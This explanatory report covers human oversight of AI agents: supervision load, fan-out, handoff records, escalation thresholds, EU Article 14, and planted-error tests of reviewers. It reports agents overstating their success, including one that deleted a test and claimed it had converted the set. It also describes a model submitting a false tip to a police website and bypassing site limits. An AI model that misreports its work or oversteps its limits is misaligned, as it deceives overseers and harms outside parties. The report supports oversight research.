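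The simulation by Zhou and colleagues is a useful model for testing screens. They fixed the agent's speed and accuracy so that only the timing of the checks varied, and they took its errors from real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item in a shopping basket. A test of screens could likewise show all clerks the same actions and randomly assign each clerk to the old or new prompt. It would measure the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the time per decision, including time spent opening sources. Clerks' confidence and satisfaction cannot replace these measures, because explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy. The test should last for weeks, because a new layout may hold people's attention only while it is unfamiliar.

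To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 45% to 60%, such a test would need about 170 wrong actions for each version of the prompt, even if every decision were independent. If 3% of the agent's proposals are wrong, that means nearly 5,700 proposals per version. Planting extra errors would reduce the number of proposals needed, but people miss more errors when errors are rare, so at least some of the clerks should see errors at the shop's actual rate.

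## Supervising several agents on long tasks

Even with well-designed approval prompts, reviewing actions one at a time works poorly when an agent takes hundreds of small actions in an hour or a developer runs several agents at once. Many users of coding agents therefore stop approving each action. They let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, which moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop."

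### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) traces this change in Claude Code usage records. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

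Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of the developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when necessary, which fits this explanation. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

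The records end in early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, so some of the shift may reflect people changing a setting that didn't suit them. Auto mode is now the default for most subscribers, and many newcomers start with far fewer prompts and never go through a period of approving everything.

### Better supervision or less of it

Experienced users may well supervise better, because someone who no longer answers routine prompts has more attention left for the few moments that matter. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

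That last figure also shows that a count of interventions proves little. Anthropic interprets more frequent interruptions by its customers as a sign of active monitoring, and less frequent ones by its staff as a sign that the agent needs less help. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, an outsider cannot tell from a change in the count whether supervision has improved.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

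The share of turns that users interrupt also depends on how long turns last. If experienced users' turns ran 1.8 times as long, the share would rise from 5% to 9% even if they interrupted no more often per minute. Anthropic adds that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the report appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

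In records from Anthropic's API, through which other companies' programs use its models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved. People tend to be less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to get right, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

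Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without manual approval would help settle the question. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. Doubling the share of sessions without approval from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, and users would be replacing approvals with interruptions. If the two rates were equal, interruptions would be doing little to replace the missing approvals.

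The most useful figure would be the share of harmful actions that people stop in time. Researchers could measure it much the way Anthropic tested permission prompts, by displaying a dangerous command mid-run and recording whether and how quickly the user interrupts. The delay matters because a deletion can finish in less than a second. To compare the two styles of supervision fairly, researchers would need to count refused prompts and interruptions together and follow the same people as they gained experience.

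### How many agents one person can handle

A supervisor who lets one agent run can start another. The kettle shop's web developer might have one agent rewriting the refund page, a second moving old orders into a new database and three more on smaller jobs. Research on robots offers a rule for how many agents she can manage.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention. The number of robots that one person can operate at the same time is the fan-out. If N is the time an agent can run unattended and I is the time each intervention takes, the fan-out is about

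N/I + 1.

Suppose each of the developer's agents runs for 12 minutes and then needs her attention for three. While one agent runs, she can attend to four others for three minutes each before the first needs her again. She can therefore handle 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents.

The number of agents one person can supervise depends only on the ratio of the two times. Cutting each intervention to a minute and a half would raise the number to nine, and so would using agents that ran for 24 minutes. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) accordingly treats both interface design and the robot's autonomy as determining how well a person can multitask.

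In Anthropic's records, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. With three-minute interventions, the formula gives 1.25, so the developer could keep up with only one such agent. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. She could supervise 16 agents that ran for 45 minutes at a time. Running several agents makes sense for long tasks, but not for the short exchanges that made up most use at the time.

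But a long turn does not prove that an agent can safely run that long. An agent that misreads the task in the first minute may work for another 44 minutes without any sign of trouble. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases its equation on a robot's activity time, the time it can act effectively before it needs a new command. For a coding agent, activity time is how long its work stays on course, and the developer may be able to learn this only by checking the work.

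### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes that the developer can switch between tasks instantly. If she needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each intervention takes five minutes instead of three. The formula then gives 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, so she can handle three agents without making any of them wait.

It also assumes that the agents take turns. In practice, two may need her at the same moment, and at other times none will. The table shows the average number of agents that would be working at any time if running times and intervention times varied randomly around their averages. It uses a standard queueing model with exponential distributions and a supervisor who deals with one agent at a time.

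| Agents started | Working on average, 3 minutes per intervention | Working on average, 5 minutes per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

With five agents and perfect timing, four would always be working while the supervisor dealt with the fifth. With random timing, only 3.2 are working on average. An agent that needs her waits almost four minutes on average, even though she is idle a fifth of the time. If she also needs two minutes to switch between agents, going from five agents to eight adds almost nothing to the number working.

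Another delay arises when the supervisor doesn't notice that a machine needs her. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a presentation by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), distinguishes this delay from the time a drone waits while the operator handles others and from the time she takes to understand and solve its problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that including such waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by as much as 67%. The main cause was the loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed her only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%. A 67% reduction would leave the developer with fewer than two agents, and a 36% reduction would leave about three.

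Other work on robots found that the simple formula can give too small a team. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest useful team was never smaller than the fan-out and was sometimes larger. The two findings could both be true, because in the table eight agents with three-minute interventions get more done than five but also spend much more time waiting. A drone may crash while it waits, whereas an agent rewriting a refund page only finishes later. An agent that answers customers falls somewhere in between.

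The same study found that the order in which the operator served the robots made a large difference, and that first come, first served was a poor choice. The developer could likewise begin with the agent whose question she can answer in ten seconds, unless another is about to do something she can't undo.

These models include how much time the supervisor spends but not how well she uses it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't show which came first. But if a busy supervisor does save time this way, a measured intervention time of three minutes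 may mean only that she has stopped checking.

### Coming back to a task

Suppose the developer returns from lunch and finds that the agent moving old orders is waiting for her decision. Scrolling through its several hundred actions would take longer than making the decision. She needs to know what she asked for, what has changed, which choices are still open and what she can undo.

| What she needs | Example | Where it should come from |
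|---|---|---|
| The goal | "Copy all orders since 2020. Do not copy card numbers." | Her own request, word for word |
| Changes made | 31,400 of 48,000 orders copied, three files edited, one test deleted | The database and the version history |
| Open choices | 212 orders have no delivery date: use the order date or leave it blank? | The agent, with the number of orders affected |
| What she can undo | File edits and copied orders, but not the notice emailed to 14 suppliers | The program's record of actions |

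Only the open choices have to come from the agent, because no other part of the program has a record of the alternatives it considered. Ordinary code should supply the rest, because an agent's own summary may be wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. At that rate, if the developer's agents complete 50 sessions a day, she will receive about one such report every day. In one case, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A list of changes drawn from the version history would have shown the deletion.

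Less serious overstatement seems to be common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

An agent can also lose information about its task. A quarter of the developers often lost progress when an agent's context (the text it can use at one time) unexpectedly reset, and 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. A record kept outside the conversation would let a new session start from the same goal and list of changes the developer uses.

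Two recent prototypes, Hedwig and the checkpoints of Zhou and colleagues, choose when to call the user. Researchers have tested both, but neither test compared ways of bringing the user up to date afterwards. A suitable experiment would give people the same half-finished task with a planted error, show some of them the agent's summary and others a record like the one above, and measure how long they took to make a sound decision and whether they found the error.

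### When an agent should stop and ask

A supervisor has less to watch for if the agent stops to ask for help when it needs it. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included vague or incomplete requests (13%) and the need for confirmation before an action (11%).

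Anthropic reads this as evidence that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The records also can't show how often the agent failed to ask when it should have.

Developers are more likely to want an agent to check in with them in situations where they have had to intervene before. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to stop at ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Limits on time and spending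 are easy to enforce because ordinary code can measure both, but recognising an ambiguous instruction takes judgment.

The comparison used for escalation also determines whether a question is worth asking. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the developer's time, including the time to recall the task, and a wrong guess would take her 30 minutes to repair. The agent should ask if its guess has more than about a 17% chance of being wrong (5/30). If 48,000 copied orders will depend on the answer, a wrong guess could take her five hours to repair, and the threshold falls below 2%.

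An agent should ask questions about the goal near the start, before much work depends on the answers. Late in a task, it can often make a reasonable guess and list it as a choice that is still open. When a developer supervises five agents, each question may delay the other four, so it helps if an agent collects its questions and keeps working on whatever doesn't depend on the answers. It should still stop before any step the developer couldn't reverse, however confident it is.

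### A mistake that went unnoticed for ten weeks

An agent can take such a step without stopping if nothing in its instructions or the surrounding program marks it as sensitive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

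On the night of 18 July 2026, the model filled in the site's tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general.

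Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not known about the tip until then, and found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It did little harm because nobody had forwarded it to investigators, but supervision of the model played no part in that. Anthropic says all the cases of this kind it has identified had minimal effects outside the company.

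A person reading the log that night would probably have recognised the problem immediately. But no user waits for the results of invented tasks on random pages, so nobody had an ordinary reason to look. Random checks would have been a weak safeguard, since a reviewer reading 1% of the runs would have had a 99% chance of missing this one. A program that listed every form sent to an outside website would have included this one the same night, although somebody would still have had to read the list. Holding each form until a person approved it could have prevented the submission.

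Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a step that doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on anyone paying attention.

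## Who is responsible, and how to test whether oversight works

Nobody stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but Anthropic later traced it, told the police and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Organisations often give one reviewer two different jobs, catching errors and answering for them afterwards, though the reviewer may be able to do only one.

### Two purposes of a human check

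*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles for a person in an automated decision. Some are corrective, such as fixing errors or biases. Others involve justifying the decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, or being accountable for it. A catch rate measures only how well someone performs the corrective roles.

Suppose the kettle shop's agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds, and the clerk who reviews its refusals catches only 30 of the mistakes. The other 70 customers get a letter that names her and invites them to object. If half of them object and she corrects 80% of those cases, another 28 customers get their refunds. She does better the second time because the customers tell her what the agent got wrong. She can also explain a refusal, and a run of similar objections may show her manager that the agent is using an old returns policy.

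Customer objections reveal only errors that hurt the customer, since a customer who receives $45 by mistake has no reason to write. They also come after the shop has acted, which is too late if the action can't be undone.

Oversight can also fail by catching most errors but leaving nobody answerable for the rest. If an anonymous contractor silently corrected 90% of the wrong refusals, the customers who were still wrongly refused would have nobody to ask for a reason or a second decision.

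### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems mainly in Article 14, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

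- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

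None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The shop's refund agent would probably never count as high-risk.

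Article 14 names automation bias, but awareness may not protect people from it. The doctors in Pakistan scored lower when they were given flawed advice, even though they had trained in judging AI output. People with the power to override also don't always use it. All of Anthropic's testers could refuse a command, yet they blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A regulator might decide that such a low catch rate is not effective oversight, but the Article sets no minimum rate and doesn't require anyone to measure it.

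### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

Green (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. If so, the policies fail and also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer every objection to an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for harm the algorithm causes.

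*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm that British police in Durham used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. The paper advises organisations to treat a system as if it acted by itself when people rely this heavily on its recommendations.

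Green's argument works even if its factual premise does not hold everywhere, as long as an organisation relies on a reviewer without knowing whether she can do the job. The premise is too broad if it means that people can never oversee a machine, since the senior trainee radiologists chose the right next step about as often with misleading AI estimates as with sensible ones.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adoption. He does not propose simply removing the reviewer. The kettle shop has no equivalent of democratic review, but it can still test its clerk before relying on her. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that EU institutions should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention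 to work correctly.

### Why the blame falls on the nearest operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how operators are blamed after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but early headlines attributed the accident to human error.

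The same thing happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been glancing down.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they can see that something is wrong but lack the information or authority to fix it. A clerk who sees a refund command but not the customer's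 message is in much the same position.

Elish analyses press coverage and public perception rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. But her argument gives the shop a reason to log more than the clerk's name and the time of her approval, which prove only that she clicked "yes". The shop should also record what her screen showed, how many cases she had to review that hour and who set that number. An investigator could then tell a careless approval from one that nobody could have got right.

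### What customers would lose without the clerk

Since the clerk catches few errors and takes the blame for the ones she misses, the shop might remove her. Customers could then lose their way to appeal. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, says that meaningful human oversight makes institutions more accountable and decisions easier to contest. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and no employee can reopen the case, the customer can only write to the agent again, and it may apply the same outdated policy.

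This justifies keeping someone who can explain and reverse decisions, but it does little to justify making her approve each one. The shop could take the clerk off routine approvals so she has time to handle objections properly. She would probably help more customers that way, provided they know they can object. The EDPS paper notes that people may not know an automated system has made a decision about them. An appeal can't undo an irreversible mistake, so decisions that risk one still need a check beforehand, and the shop has to find out whether that check works.

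### Conditions for a meaningful check

Whichever job the clerk does, she needs enough time, the relevant information, competence in the subject, authority to refuse, and protection from punishment for refusing. These conditions don't guarantee a good review, but a review can be worthless if any one of them is missing.

To give reviewers enough time, the EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight. It also recommends plain-language reasons for each decision, and reviewers who know the field and have practised on known failures. The oversight procedure should be reconsidered whenever the system changes, according to the checklist, because an update can make the reviewers' training obsolete. For example, the shop's clerk may have learned to look for invented return policies, but the provider's new model may get policies right and confuse customers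 with similar names.

Oversight can fail when reviewers have no authority. In 2020, Britain's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS paper, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Penalties for refusing are harder to see, because they can come from an ordinary productivity target. Suppose the clerk must handle 90 cases an hour, or one every 40 seconds. Approving a case takes her 30 seconds, but refusing one takes five minutes because she has to write a reason and settle the complaint herself. If she refuses a share x of cases, her average time is 30 + 270x seconds, so she falls behind once she refuses more than about 3.7% of them. If 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, she can't refuse them all and still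 meet her target, even if her manager sincerely tells her to refuse whatever looks wrong.

Reviewers may also hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. The EDPS checklist therefore calls for a formal power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. That protection has to cover unnecessary halts too, because a clerk who has seen a colleague lose her bonus over a false alarm will hesitate to stop the agent.

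### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who meets all these conditions today may not meet them in two years. Someone who only reviews gets little practice at the task itself and may lose the skill she needs to recognise a wrong answer.

Elish connects this problem with the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall, though they had enough time and height to do so. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they monitored systems more than they flew. Commentators have suggested that loss of skill was a main cause, but no one can tell from a single crash how much it contributed compared with panic, confusing alarms and controls that hid each pilot's actions from the other.

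In the Polish colonoscopy study in Sánchez's 2026 review, doctors' detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth in relative terms after their centres introduced AI, though a change in patients could explain some of the drop. These doctors still performed the procedures, so they got more practice than someone who only approves finished work. It is unknown whether clerks or programmers lose skill at a similar rate.

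A loss of that size would lower the shop clerk's correction rate by a fifth, from the 60% assumed earlier to 48%. Her break-even point would rise from an agent error rate of about 1.6% to about 2%. Her review of an agent with a 2% error rate would then go from slightly useful to having no net benefit, even though the agent and the procedure had not changed.

The EDPS checklist recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and periodically testing how well they decide without the system's help. The shop could give the clerk ten complaints a week with no proposal from the agent and have an experienced colleague check her answers. At five minutes per complaint, this would take her 50 minutes a week. It would give her practice and show whether her unaided accuracy is falling. New clerks need this more, because those who join after the shop starts using the agent may never have learned to settle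 a complaint themselves.

### Measuring a check with planted errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors a reviewer has missed, but planting known errors provides a way to measure this. The EDPS checklist recommends doing so regularly and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, provided that the tests don't harm anyone or interfere with the reviewers' work.

The shop would start with past cases whose correct outcome it knows. It would change one thing in each, such as the amount, the customer or the remedy, and put the cases into the clerk's normal queue unmarked. The program must intercept her answer so that approving a planted error never pays anyone. The planted errors should resemble those the agent really makes, which the shop can learn from its random audits. If it plants only obvious errors, such as $4,500 refunds for $45 kettles, it will measure only whether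 she is paying attention.

Suppose the clerk catches 12 of 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 30%. A sample of 40 leaves considerable uncertainty, which Wilson's method expresses as an interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is 0.3, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The centre of the interval is 0.318 and the margin is 0.137, so her true catch rate is plausibly between about 18% and 45%. The shop can be fairly confident that she misses more than half of errors like these. To estimate her rate to within five percentage points, the shop would need about 320 planted errors.

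The catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a clerk who refused everything would catch every error. Suppose an experienced colleague confirms that 300 of the agent's other decisions were right, and the clerk refused six of them. Her false-alarm rate is 2%, with an interval of roughly 1% to 4%. She refuses wrong proposals 15 times as often as right ones, so she is evidently reading them.

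She may still make the results worse. If every catch leads to a correct outcome and every false alarm to a wrong one, she breaks even when the agent is wrong 6.25% of the time (0.02 divided by 0.32). If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, she would correct 15 of the 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and add 19 new ones. But at the extremes of the two intervals, the break-even point could be as low as 2% or as high as 19%. A test of this size can show that the clerk misses many errors, but not whether she helps the shop overall.

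The shop therefore also needs to compare results with and without the clerk's review. The program already stores the agent's original proposal for every case. An experienced colleague can take a random sample of real cases, work out the right outcome without seeing who decided what, and score both the proposal and the clerk's final decision. Comparing the scores shows directly how many errors the clerk removed and how many she added, including false alarms that she later put right.

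Such a comparison can't show how the reviewer's presence affects everyone else, for example whether the developers test the agent less because they count on her. To measure that, the shop would have to run whole teams or branches with and without a reviewer, which is practical only where mistakes do little harm and can be undone. The shop would also have to check about 1,500 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% error rate from a 5% one.

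Clerks who know about the planted errors may pay more attention. The EDPS checklist treats this as a benefit and lists the tests among the ways to keep people vigilant. But a one-week test will overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year, so the shop should keep planting a few errors year-round. It should also avoid punishing clerks for misses, because a frightened clerk can raise her catch rate by refusing more.

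### Why override rates and review times are weak substitutes

Many organisations already record how often reviewers override a system and how long they take, because both figures are in the log. The EDPS checklist lists override frequency and error detection as possible measures of oversight. But an override shows only that the reviewer disagreed, and she may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If her override rate falls from 5% to 2%, the system may have improved or she may have stopped reading. Planting errors in the system's output can distinguish the two, because the share she catches will stay the same if the system has improved and drop if she has stopped reading.

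A very short review time can show that the clerk didn't read the letter, since nobody reads two pages in three seconds. A longer time proves little, because the clerk may have spent four minutes on a phone call instead. If the shop sets a minimum review time, recorded times will rise whether or not the clerk catches more errors.
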